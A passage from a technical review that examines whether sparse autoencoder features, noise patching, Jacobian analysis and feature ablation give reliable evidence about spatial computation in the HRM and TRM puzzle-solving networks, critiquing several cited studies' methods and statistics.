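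In the frozen decoder, the feature directions are random and never change, so training can adjust only which inputs activate each feature. In the frozen encoder, the encoder weights are random and fixed, which largely fixes the inputs that activate each feature. Training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and can turn, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, a turn of at most about 37 degrees. This third baseline was added because ordinary SAEs seemed to learn little about directions early in training. After 5% of training, one SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most of its directions were still close to their random starting points.

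The comparison used three tests besides reconstruction. The interpretability test checks the usual automatic descriptions of features. A language model uses each description to predict which of 100 new texts activate the feature, and random guessing would score 0.5. In sparse probing, a researcher picks the feature that best tracks a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how well that feature alone classifies new texts. Causal editing transfers feature values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit changes the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for which language Parisians speak as French.

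The best baseline on each test came close to the trained SAE or slightly beat it, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But a different baseline can be the best on each test. The full scores for one SAE type on Gemma-2-2B are more mixed:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
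| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Only the soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE on causal editing, and it is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction, just as the (0.8, 0.6) feature in the maze example had a component of 0.6 along p. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 can reflect a lot of learning. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random starting direction has practically no chance of being within 0.8 of any given true feature, but a partial alignment may be enough for an edit to work.

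The trained SAEs also beat the baselines more often than you would expect from the best scores. In 30 comparisons with frozen variants, their advantage was statistically significant in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for sparse probing and 20 for causal editing. Each variant had only three training runs, so the comparisons without a significant difference don't show that the trained and frozen dictionaries were equally good.

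The interpretability scores are the most relevant to corridor features because they measure whether somebody can describe a feature. Even with a random encoder, roughly 30% of features scored above 0.7. Someone who searches a dictionary for its most readable features would therefore find some even if the encoder had never been trained. The same search on a maze solver might be easier, because random directions could well produce maps that follow walls and corridors, or harder, because a dictionary of 2,048 features offers fewer chance matches than one of 73,728. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

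### The same data, different features

If an SAE recovered a network's own units, retraining it from different random starting weights should produce the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed that determines the starting weights. They then paired up the features of the two dictionaries as well as possible and counted a pair as shared if the encoder directions and the decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

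The two runs shared 42% of their features on the small model Pythia-160M and 30% on Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary was larger. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical run matched nothing in the other eight.

Readability was a poor predictor of which features would reappear in a second run. Shared features had better descriptions on average, but many unshared ones were also easy to describe. For example, one run produced a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. The most similar available feature in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10.

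This instability is probably milder in the puzzle solvers, whose dictionaries are small and trained with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in smaller dictionaries and in SAEs with an L1 penalty, and earlier work on small L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 found that runs shared over 90% of features. But these results come from models trained on text, so checking whether they hold for mazes requires training a second SAE.

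In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) asked what the unstable features are. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature in one run reappeared in the other 95. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of the other runs or almost none. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

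Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number compensates for unstable features being active less often. The unstable features were also more superficial. Automatic descriptions mentioned word fragments for 39% of them, compared with 11% of the stable ones.

Even the unstable features had some consistent structure. Together, they covered nearly the same region of activation space in every run, although each run divided it differently. In the maze example, every run might find the plane that contains c and p, but one might describe it with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) while another uses (0.8, 0.6) and a different second direction. The choice of directions may therefore depend on the training run, even though the plane is a property of the network.

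Reappearing across seeds is therefore a reasonable minimum requirement for a corridor feature, but it isn't evidence that the network uses the feature. In the maze example, the output doesn't depend on c, but a feature along c would probably still be very stable because c is in the input and varies a lot from cell to cell.

### Merged and absorbed features

Dictionary size also affects which features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define canonical units as unique, complete and indivisible. They found that SAE features are incomplete and can be divided further.

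"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested completeness by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed their information entirely. Others made it worse because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already captured, though they could replace existing features instead. To test whether features are divisible, the paper trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a first. A feature for Albert Einstein split into features such as science, Germany and famous people. The second SAE explained only about 55% of the variation in the directions, so many features split imperfectly.

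Leask and colleagues explain the merging with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary with six features, one for each colour and each shape, needs two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the larger dictionary, even if the network handles colour and shape separately. A feature for a pair of corridors or Sudoku boxes could be a similar merger. It would then show that two things often occur together in the puzzles, but not that the network has a unit to compare them.

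Absorption, a related problem, occurs when one feature implies another. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) demonstrates it with four made-up features and an SAE with four entries. When the features were active independently, the SAE recovered all four. When feature 1 could be active only if feature 0 was, the SAE instead learned one entry that was active for feature 0 except when feature 1 was present, and another that combined the directions of both features. This describes the data just as well with fewer active entries.

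Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. One SAE feature was active on most words that start with S and looked like a first-letter feature. On the word "short", it was inactive and a separate feature for that word was active instead. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on whether the model could name the first letter. When they first took the "starts with S" direction out of that feature, removing what was left had no significant effect. So the model was using first-letter information carried by the "short" feature rather than by the readable first-letter feature. They found this pattern, called absorption, in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

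In puzzles, one property of a cell often implies another. For example, every cell on a solution path is open, and every junction belongs to a corridor. A corridor feature might therefore be inactive at junctions because a junction feature has absorbed it. Removing the corridor feature would then have no effect at junctions, where the network has to choose a route, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the choice doesn't depend on corridors.

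Explanations in which one feature drives another are also weak because the SAE can exaggerate the effect. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, removed single features from small language models and found that the set of active features in the next layer's TopK SAE changed in 74–89% of cases. Features that switched on or off accounted for most of the change in the coefficients, and translating them back into activations gave a larger change than the one in the model itself. This happens mostly because TopK has a hard cutoff. In a ReLU SAE, such switches accounted for only 5% of the change, so the puzzle dictionaries should be less affected.

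### "Reasoning features" and surface cues

The question about corridor features and planning has a close parallel in language models. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, looked for SAE features that are active when a model uses the vocabulary of human reasoning. They found some that seemed to match uncertainty, exploration and reflection. Amplifying these features raised scores on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2% and lengthened the written reasoning by 20.5%. They also report that the features exist only in models with reasoning abilities.

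Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether features selected for being more active on reasoning text respond to reasoning or just to its typical words. For each of the top 100 candidates in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they inserted a few of the words most associated with it, such as "wait", into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the combination, 45–90% of the candidates became significantly more active.

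For features that passed this test, a language model wrote counterexamples, which were either texts without reasoning that should activate the feature or paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. Ma and colleagues examined 248 features in this way and classified none of them as a genuine reasoning feature.

One explanation is that the sparsity penalty favors a strong cue over information spread across many directions. Suppose an activation has one cue of size 1, plus a richer component of the same total size spread evenly over 100 directions, so that each has a typical size of 0.1. With a λ of 0.4, the best sparse code shrinks every coefficient by 0.2 and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue survives at 0.8, while about 95% of the other coefficients disappear. The SAE then has a clear feature for the cue and almost nothing for the richer component, even if the reasoning happens there.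 In a maze solver, the layout could be the cue and the search for a route could be the spread-out component. The bias depends on how large λ is compared with the activations, so it could be small in the puzzle dictionaries.

Ma and colleagues set a demanding standard, and some features could fail it without being superficial. Their 45–90% range includes small increases in activity. In the combination with the lowest figure, 45 of the 100 features had an increase, which was large for 23, medium for 6 and small for 16. The search for counterexamples allowed up to ten rounds of attempts per feature. Chanin and colleagues' first-letter feature was inactive on "short" even though it tracked something the model used, so gaps in a feature's activity don't prove that its label is wrong.

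The gains that Galichin and colleagues report are compatible with these results. Amplifying a feature for "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often, and so produce longer and sometimes better answers, even if the feature doesn't represent reflection. The feature would then have a real causal effect but a misleading label, like the (0.8, 0.6) feature in the maze.

### Usefulness without the model's own units

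Several of these critics still think SAEs are worth using. Leask and colleagues write that SAEs "may still be useful tools", and advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose call the learned features a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space". On this view, a feature can suggest a good hypothesis without being one of the network's own units. In the maze example, the (0.8, 0.6) feature would have led a researcher to roughly the right cells, and an experiment that varied c and p separately could then have identified p.

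This seems right for discovery, where instability is less of a problem because researchers may find something with each new seed that they missed with the last one. They can also combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, kept those most likely to reappear and briefly trained the result. The new dictionary was more stable than an ordinary one and explained almost as much variance.

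But the argument assumes that SAE features are better leads than a researcher could get with less effort. If random directions in HRM's states gave equally readable corridor maps, training an SAE would add little to the search. Korznikov and colleagues' scores suggest that SAE features have a real but sometimes small advantage in language models, and the advantage could be quite different for mazes.

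The usefulness of SAEs for discovering features also doesn't support claims that a network lacks a feature. Paulo and Belrose describe the hope that SAEs could list every feature in a model, which might let researchers verify that it will never lie. A dictionary can't support such a conclusion if a third of its features appear in none of eight other dictionaries. For the same reason, a researcher who finds no corridor feature in one HRM dictionary has learned little about whether HRM represents corridors.

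## Do perturbations of the hidden state confirm the spatial picture?

Miyanishi and Morimura base their main claims on finite-noise patching, which doesn't need a sparse autoencoder. In both HRM and TRM, the resulting change is concentrated near the disturbed cell, but much of that concentration may come from the disturbed cell itself.

### Adding noise to one cell

The method compares two runs on the same puzzle. The first is an ordinary run. In the second, the researchers add random noise σε to the vector at one cell v, where ε is a list of 512 independent standard normal numbers and σ sets the size of the noise. They then measure how far the vector at each cell u has moved:

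```
A[u,v] = ‖z_patched[u] − z_clean[u]‖
```

The locality score is the share of the total change that falls in a neighbourhood N(v):

```
L(v) = (sum of A[u,v] over u in N(v)) / (sum of A[u,v] over all u)
```

In Sudoku, the neighbourhood is the 3×3 box that contains v, and in ARC-AGI it is the object. In a maze, it is v plus the cells one step away along the path. Miyanishi and Morimura fix these neighbourhoods before measuring anything, so they don't choose a segment after seeing the effect. The baseline is the score an even spread would give.

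Suppose noise at the middle cell of a five-cell path moves the five cells' vectors by 1, 1, 6, 1 and 1. The total change is 10, and the middle three cells account for 8 of it, so the score is 0.8. An even spread would score 3/5, or 0.6, so this counts as local.

The within-H score measures how noise added to the state z_H changes z_H during the same cycle. The within-L score does the same for the state z_L. The cross-HH score measures how noise in z_H affects z_H in a later cycle.

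### High-level states score as more local

| Network | Task | Puzzles | Baseline | Within-H score | Score ÷ baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | Maze | 50 | 0.026 | 0.373 | 14 |
| HRM | Sudoku | 30 | 0.111 | 0.374 | 3.4 |
| HRM | ARC-AGI | 30 | 0.384 | 0.619 | 1.6 |
| TRM | Maze | 50 | 0.026 | 0.580 | 22 |
| TRM | Sudoku | 30 | 0.111 | 0.193 | 1.7 |
| TRM | ARC-AGI | 30 | 0.314 | 0.754 | 2.4 |

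All six within-H scores are above their baselines, and each is at least as high as the within-L score for the same network and task. This fits poorly with the idea that the high-level state does global planning while the low-level state handles local detail.

The gap between the within-H and within-L scores varies widely. For TRM on mazes, the within-H score is 0.580 and the within-L score is 0.032, barely above the baseline. For HRM on Sudoku, the two scores are nearly equal, at 0.374 and 0.371, and their confidence intervals overlap.

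Miyanishi and Morimura also say that the concentration is strongest in TRM. That holds for mazes and for ARC-AGI, though the two networks were run on different editions of ARC-AGI. But on Sudoku, HRM's score is almost twice TRM's.

They propose that local changes become a global solution because z_H writes locally within a cycle and later cycles spread the result. TRM's results fit this well on mazes, where the score falls from 0.580 within a cycle to 0.039 across cycles, and reasonably well on ARC-AGI, where it falls from 0.754 to 0.434. On Sudoku, the score rises slightly, from 0.193 to 0.210.

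### When weak effects look widespread

If the noise is too weak, its effect on the answer may be too small to interpret. For mazes and Sudoku, Miyanishi and Morimura therefore chose σ so that accuracy at the disturbed cell would fall by roughly 30%, a drop they call the self-drop. For ARC-AGI, they made the noise as strong as the signal.

The self-drop matters because some of their plots divide the effect at each distance by the effect at the source. Suppose noise lowers accuracy by 0.30 at the source and by 0.015 at distant cells. The distant effect is 5% of the source effect, and the plot falls steeply. If later updates remove most of the noise, accuracy might fall by only 0.02 at the source but still by 0.015 at distant cells. The distant effect is then 75% of the source effect, so the plot suggests broad influence even though the distant cells are affected no more than before.

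Miyanishi and Morimura treat a self-drop below 0.1 as a warning sign and also report the accuracy drops before division. They caution that several of TRM's cross-cycle results on Sudoku are broad or limited by noise.

The locality score is also a ratio, so it can mislead in a similar way. A strong disturbance and a faint residue both score at the baseline if they are spread evenly over every cell. Interpreting a low score as evidence of global computation therefore requires checking the size of the effect.

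### Noise that stays in place

The problem with high scores is that they can occur even when noise spreads no more to nearby cells than to distant ones. In the five-cell example, the four undisturbed cells all changed by the same amount, and the score was above the baseline only because so much of the change stayed at the source. Without the source cell, the two neighbours would have half of the remaining change, which is exactly chance.

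The published baselines show that the source cell counts towards the score. In Sudoku, the baseline of 0.111 is 9/81, which includes all nine cells of the box. In a maze, counting the source cell and its two neighbours, a baseline of 0.026 implies a path of about 115 cells, which is plausible because Maze-Hard routes are longer than 110. Without the source cell, the path would be about 77 cells long, shorter than any route in the dataset.

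There are two good reasons to expect noise to stay in place. First, a Transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so a disturbance tends to persist unless something removes it. Second, if z_H is the current answer, as Jolicoeur-Martineau interprets it, noise in one cell changes the answer for that cell, and the other cells needn't change immediately.

Suppose a share s of the change stays at the source and the rest spreads evenly over all the other cells. On Sudoku, the score would then be s + 0.1(1 − s), because eight of the other 80 cells are in the same box. HRM's score of 0.374 would mean s is about 0.30, and TRM's score of 0.193 would mean it is about 0.10. On mazes, the same reasoning gives about 0.36 for HRM and 0.57 for TRM. These values are all plausible, so the scores alone can't show that neighbouring cells exchange information. Miyanishi and Morimura describe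 the map of within-H effects for HRM on mazes as "strongly diagonal", where the diagonal is each cell's effect on itself.

Their breakdown of effects by Sudoku rule is a more direct check because it excludes the source cell. The effects of noise stay close to chance for rows, columns and boxes. The breakdown uses maps averaged over puzzles, so it doesn't measure exactly the same thing as the locality score. But it suggests that the score on Sudoku is above the baseline mostly because the noise stays in the cell where the researchers added it.

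### What noise can say about a feature

Even without this problem, a locality score would be indirect evidence for a corridor or box feature. The noise perturbs all 512 dimensions at once and has a typical length of about 22.6σ. Its typical size along any one feature's direction is σ, or about 4% of that length. If that direction carried information along a corridor and the other dimensions did not, the score would barely reflect it.

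In mazes, the neighbourhood isn't a corridor either. If noise in the middle of a 12-cell corridor spread evenly through that corridor and nowhere else, the corridor effect would be about as clear as possible, but the score would be only 3/12, or 0.25, which is lower than HRM's actual score. Noise that never left its cell would score 1. Miyanishi and Morimura's description of their results as writes to a "local same-segment channel" suits Sudoku and ARC-AGI better than mazes.

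A path of about 115 cells is roughly as long as one solution route, so the measurement seems to leave out open cells outside that route. If HRM compares two candidate corridors and rejects one, the measurement may not include the rejected corridor.

For Sudoku, the neighbourhood does match a segment used to label features. But the best example of a Sudoku feature affects two boxes, and noise that spreads from one to the other counts against locality. The outcomes also differ, because patching measures any change in the hidden state, including changes that don't affect the logits, whereas Miyanishi and Morimura measured how much removing Sudoku features changed the logits.

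Disturbing one component at a time can also hide interactions between components, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) warn about activation patching in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. Noise in one Sudoku cell will have little effect if other cells can rule out the same digit, just as disturbing a feature has little effect if the model has backup copies of it.

### A disagreement with the Jacobian

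Miyanishi and Morimura also calculated the Jacobian, which describes the effect of very small changes. For each source cell v and target cell u, it gives a 512 by 512 matrix of derivatives. They reduce this matrix to a number, K[u,v], the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Their Jacobian locality score is the share of the influence on a cell that comes from that same cell, averaged over the grid.

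| Network | Task | Low-level update | High-level update |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | Maze | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| HRM | Sudoku | 0.289 | 0.205 |
| HRM | ARC-AGI | 0.541 | 0.537 |
| TRM | Maze | 0.576 | 0.701 |
| TRM | Sudoku | 0.372 | 0.368 |
| TRM | ARC-AGI | 0.632 | 0.681 |

In the Jacobian analysis, HRM's low-level update is more local than its high-level update on mazes and Sudoku, but this difference doesn't appear in noise patching. The two methods differ most for TRM's low-level state on mazes. By the Jacobian, 58% of the influence on a cell comes from that cell itself, but in noise patching, only about 3% of the change occurs at the patched cell and its neighbours.

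The two methods also disagree about Sudoku's rules. In HRM's low-level update, about 25% of the Jacobian's influence between different cells is between cells in the same column but different boxes, compared with 7.5% by chance. Noise patching stays near chance for every rule, as does removing the top features. (The rules treat rows and columns alike, so a particular preference for columns probably says something about this network, such as how it encodes position.)

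Miyanishi and Morimura's explanation, that sensitivity to the rules is a collective property, is reasonable for the features. It also fits Rodrigues and Kang's finding that intervening on whole states changes HRM's behaviour more than removing SAE features does.

But the explanation doesn't work as well for the noise, which perturbs all the directions at once. For small noise, the change at u is approximately the Jacobian matrix times σε, and the average squared length of that product is σ²K[u,v]². So A[u,v] should be roughly σK[u,v], and the two methods should show the same preference for columns. Since they don't, either the noise is too large for the linear approximation, or the methods differ in which updates they cover or how they measure the effect. Repeating the patching with progressively smaller σ would help distinguish these possibilities. If the column preference appeared at small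 σ, it would be a real property of the network's response to tiny changes that is overwhelmed by larger disturbances.

Unlike noise patching, the Jacobian analysis includes a measure for whole corridors. It compares the average influence between cells in the same segment with the average between cells in different segments, then divides the ratio by one plus the locality score. The same-segment average includes each cell's influence on itself, so the ratio can be high even if cells influence others in their segment no more than cells elsewhere. Undoing the division by one plus the locality score gives a ratio of about 26.5 for TRM's high-level update on mazes. If 70% of the influence on a cell came from itself and the rest came evenly from a 115-cell path, ten-cell corridors would give a ratio of about 28.

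The same calculation for HRM's low-level update on Sudoku gives a measured ratio of 6.0, compared with 4.5 from self-influence alone. The difference could reflect a real preference for boxes, at least for very small changes.

### Restricting where a network can look

Blocking a network's access to nearby cells tests more directly whether it needs them. Shen, Su and Kyrillidis (2026) did this in *One Model, Two Roles* with a close relative of HRM and TRM. Their network uses the same four-layer Transformer for both kinds of update, as TRM does, but they trained it with HRM's one-step gradient.

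They blocked attention to selected cells without retraining the network, and tested five independently trained copies on 1,000 puzzles per task. In Sudoku, a cell's neighbourhood was the 20 other cells in its row, column and box. In mazes, it was the surrounding 5×5 window. As a control, they allowed each cell to attend to a random set of other cells of the same size. The results for low-level updates were:

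| Cells the update can attend to | Sudoku cells correct | Sudokus solved | Maze cells correct | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 83.6% | 55.2% | 99.0% | 71.0% |
| Neighbourhood only | 64.2% | 12.8% | 93.8% | 1.6% |
| Random set of the same size | 51.1% | 0.0% | 84.6% | 0.0% |
| All except the neighbourhood | 53.7% | 0.0% | 84.5% | 0.0% |

This is better evidence of spatial computation than the noise scores. Blocking most of the grid probably does some damage just because the network never saw such restrictions in training, but that applies to the random control too. On mazes, the network gets many more cells right with the true neighbourhood than with the random one, so the location of the cells matters as well as their number. On Sudoku, the difference is in the same direction but narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.053).

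Local attention is clearly not enough for a full solution, since the network solves almost no mazes with it. High-level updates seem to provide some of the wider view. Confining those updates to the neighbourhood lowered the share of mazes solved from 71.0% to 55.4%, while blocking the neighbourhood had no clear effect. Sudoku was quite different. There, confining high-level updates to the neighbourhood left 51.2% of puzzles solved, but blocking it left only 0.8%. A Sudoku neighbourhood contains every cell that the rules connect to the source, so even the "global" updates depend heavily on it. (Shen and colleagues left the last high-level update in each cycle alone, because changing it would directly alter the answer.)

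Shen and colleagues also found that low-level updates attend more locally than high-level ones, in every layer and on both tasks. This finding and the noise-patching result could both be true of the same network, even though they seem opposed. The neighbourhoods in the attention measure exclude the attending cell, while the noise scores include the source cell. A high-level vector could therefore keep most of its own content and still draw the little it adds from across the grid. The states that Shen and colleagues decoded fit this description, since z_H always decodes to a complete candidate solution while z_L leaves some cells undecided.

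Another result connects local attention with Sudoku's rules. When Shen and colleagues made the low-level updates attend equally to everything, the network made more mistakes, and those mistakes also broke the rules more often. The number of cells involved in rule violations rose from 0.84 to 1.41 per wrong cell. Doing the same to the high-level updates had no clear effect.

These experiments make it likely that such networks use nearby and rule-linked cells, but they don't test corridors. A 5×5 window in a maze includes cells on the far side of a wall, which may be far away by any open route. An experiment on corridors would need to compare cells in the same corridor with equally close cells behind a wall.

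### Indoor scenes

Miyanishi and Morimura also tried their approach on MTU3D, a much larger model that links language to objects in three-dimensional scenes. They used 30 indoor scenes from the ScanNet dataset and defined an object's neighbourhood by physical distance, so that it contained about seven other objects.

Where visual features enter the part of the model that interprets them, corrupting one object mostly affected nearby objects. The locality score was 0.479, compared with a baseline of 0.359, and attention at that point was also local, at 0.438. The effects varied a lot by object, with some concentrated nearby and others spread throughout the scene.

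In every layer of the model's four-layer encoder, attention and the Jacobian were both well above the baseline for locality. But when the researchers restored an object's activation and measured the recovery, the effect was no more local than chance in any layer. A model can therefore attend to nearby objects without its activations having similarly local effects, which is a good reason not to treat spatial attention maps as causal evidence.

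Miyanishi and Morimura suggest that the contrast with HRM and TRM comes from recursion, because the puzzle solvers repeatedly update the same states and MTU3D's encoder doesn't. That could be right, but MTU3D also differs in its size, training and task, and restoring an activation isn't the same intervention as adding noise. MTU3D's baseline also counts only pairs of different objects, whereas the puzzle baselines include the source cell. If the puzzle scores left out the source too, HRM and TRM might look much more like MTU3D's encoder.

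## Does removing the top features do more harm than removing random ones?

Rodrigues and Kang removed the 50 most active SAE features from HRM and, in a separate run, 50 random ones. They found no clear difference in the harm to HRM's answers on Sudoku, mazes or ARC-AGI-2, and concluded that HRM spreads its computation across its hidden states instead of relying on a few important features. That may be right, but much of the damage they measured could come from the SAE itself, which would make the comparison weaker evidence about features than it seems.

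### Probes for broken rules

Before using SAEs, Rodrigues and Kang trained linear probes on HRM's states. Three of their Sudoku probes come close to the idea of a constraint group, predicting whether the digit now in a cell appears more than once in its row, its column or its box. Their accuracy on z_H is about 74% at the first step and about 88% at the last. Last-step accuracy on z_L is almost the same. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better on Sudoku, so the linear ones don't seem to miss much.

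These accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing how common each label is. HRM gets about 80% of Sudoku cells right by the last step, so a probe that always guessed "correct" would score about 80% at predicting whether a cell is correct, compared with 82.5% for the trained probe. If one cell in eight broke the row rule, a rule probe that always answered "no violation" would score 87.5%. Some of the rise from 74% to 88% could also come from violations becoming rarer as HRM improves its answer.

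Rodrigues and Kang then removed the probes' directions from the state during a run, and compared the damage with that from removing random directions. On both Sudoku and mazes, removing the probes' directions had an effect close to zero, about as large as that of removing random ones. They conclude that HRM doesn't particularly depend on the probes' directions.

The experiment can't separate box violations from row and column violations, though, because the three probe directions are nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. Removing the "box violation" direction therefore removes most of the other two as well. All three seem to reflect a general signal that something is wrong with a cell.

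Even that general direction isn't well defined. Probes for the same rule trained with different random seeds have a similarity of only about 0.71, so the choice of seed changes the direction more than the choice of rule does. If a researcher removes one seed's direction, another seed's direction keeps about 70% of its length (the square root of 1 − 0.71²), and HRM could still use the information that remains there. The null result is therefore good evidence that HRM doesn't especially depend on these particular directions, but weak evidence that it doesn't use information about violations.

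Some of the maze directions are even less reproducible. The similarity between seeds is 0.02 for dead ends and 0.07 for junctions, while two random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.035. The probes for these two properties are still right 84% and 78% of the time. Removing one of their directions would be much like removing a random one, so a null result would not be surprising.

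Rodrigues and Kang also define a junction broadly, as a cell with two or more passable neighbours, which includes ordinary cells in the middle of a corridor. None of their maze targets identifies which corridor a cell belongs to.

### SAE features for broken rules

An SAE might still have a separate feature for each rule, even though the probes don't. To check, Rodrigues and Kang correlated each Sudoku feature's activity with yes-or-no targets, such as whether the cell is a clue, whether its digit is correct and whether it breaks each rule. They counted a feature as specialised if its largest correlation was more than twice its next largest.

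No feature met this criterion. The one that best matched box violations had a correlation of 0.41 with them, but 0.40 with another target. Among the listed features, one for clues came closest, with a correlation of 0.39 with clues and 0.21 with another target. For most of the leading features, the first correlation was only 1.0 to 1.3 times the second.

The criterion is hard to meet for the three rules, because a wrong digit often breaks more than one of them. A feature that tracked box violations perfectly would correlate with row violations as strongly as the two labels correlate with each other. If that correlation is above 0.5, even a perfect box feature would fail the criterion.

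The targets are also poorly suited to finding a feature for a particular box. Suppose a tenth of all cells break the box rule, equally often in every box, and a feature is active on exactly the violating cells in the top-left box. The feature would detect violations in that box perfectly, but its correlation with the general label "box violation" would be only about 0.32, which would make it look about as weak as the features that Rodrigues and Kang list. Their results are evidence against general rule features such as "this cell breaks the box rule", but testing whether a feature is specific to one box would require a separate label for each box.

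### The top 50 against a random 50

In their more important experiment, Rodrigues and Kang compared the effect of removing the top 50 features, ranked by activation magnitude, with that of removing 50 random ones. They used SAEs with 2,048 features and a λ of 0.01, and ran the comparison on 300 Sudokus, 300 mazes and 150 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The figures below are changes in percentage points from a run with no intervention.

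| Task | Measure | Top 50 | Random 50 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Cells correct | −3.63 | −3.42 | 0.22 |
| Maze | Valid paths | −2.99 | −3.35 | 0.18 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Coloured cells correct | +1.27 | +1.28 | 0.94 |

The paper reports the Sudoku result inconsistently. The main text gives the figure for removing random features as −3.40 with a p-value of 0.43, while the appendix gives −3.42 with a p-value of 0.22 in one place and 0.23 in another. None of these p-values is close to significance, so the conclusion doesn't change.

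If the p-value of 0.22 on Sudoku comes from a paired t-test, the 95% confidence interval for the extra harm done by removing the top set runs from about −0.1 to 0.55 points. Even the upper end is less than half a cell per puzzle, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of a difference.

Rodrigues and Kang also varied the number of features they removed on Sudoku:

| Features removed | Top | Random | p |
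|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −3.08 | −2.13 | 0.0003 |
| 32 | −12.12 | −12.37 | 0.45 |
| 50 | −3.63 | −3.42 | 0.23 |
| 64 | −3.92 | −4.44 | 0.085 |

Removing the top 16 features does more harm than removing 16 random ones, by almost one point. This difference would easily remain significant after correcting for the four comparisons, so the most active features aren't quite interchangeable with random ones. But the difference is gone by 32 features, and at 64 removing random features seems to do slightly more harm.

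The results for 32 features are strange. Removing 32 lowers performance by about 12 points, while removing 50 lowers it by less than 4. The top 50 should include the top 32, so removing another 18 features would have to undo most of the damage. This is possible because features can offset one another, but it would be quite a coincidence for the random set to show the same jump. More likely, something else about these runs was different, such as the SAE or the puzzles. Rodrigues and Kang don't explain it.

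### Retraining HRM without the shortcut

The one-step gradient approximation may explain the missing difference, since this training shortcut may keep HRM's intermediate states from forming neat features. Rodrigues and Kang tested this by training two new HRMs on Sudoku with the same data and random seed, one with the shortcut and the other with backpropagation through time within each pass.

They trained a new SAE for each model, this time with a λ of 0.003, and repeated the removals on 200 puzzles.

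| Training | Top 50 | Random 50 | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient | −1.59 | −1.37 | 0.39 |
| Backpropagation through time | −29.64 | −29.63 | 0.93 |

Neither model had a specialised feature, and removing the top features didn't do significantly more harm than removing random ones in either model. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the shortcut isn't the root cause of the distributed computation. They also think fuller training makes the SAE features matter more, since removing them did much more damage in the second model.

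The two runs did suspiciously similar damage in the second model. A random set of 50 would share only one feature with the top 50 on average, yet the two averages differ by 0.01 points. The results must also have been close on individual puzzles, because a p-value of 0.93 with such a small average difference implies that the gap between the two runs had a standard deviation of at most about three cells, while both runs lost about 24 of the 81 cells. It would be surprising if two almost entirely different sets of features did such similar damage, so most of it may well have come from something the two runs had in common.

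### The damage done by the SAE

The run that removes the top features and the run that removes random ones both continue from the SAE's imperfect copy of the activation, while the comparison run keeps the original. The measured loss in both therefore includes the harm from using the copy.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) describe this problem and two ways around it in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. When they study single features in a language model, their baseline is a run with the full SAE reconstruction, so it differs from the test run only in whether the feature is present. When they remove sets of features, they add the original reconstruction error back after decoding.

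Rodrigues and Kang don't appear to report a run on the complete copy or a corrected run, so we can only infer the size of the SAE's contribution. If the copy alone lowered the Sudoku score by 3.3 points, the top features would account for only 0.33 of the 3.63-point drop and the random features for 0.12 of the 3.42-point drop. Removing the top set would then be nearly three times as harmful as removing the random set, even though the published drops are almost the same.

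If the two kinds of harm simply add up, the gap of 0.21 points between the sets stays the same however much harm the copy does. The finding that removing the top 50 does little extra harm therefore still holds. But we can't conclude that both sets of features matter about equally, because it's possible that neither matters much.

The harms from removing features may not be additive in the model trained with backpropagation through time. If that model normally gets about 80% of cells right, as the released HRM does, a loss of nearly 30 points takes it to about 50%. Rodrigues and Kang's single-pass Transformer, which hardly ever solves a puzzle, gets about 61%. Once the model's accuracy is as low as 50%, removing an important feature might not make a noticeable difference.

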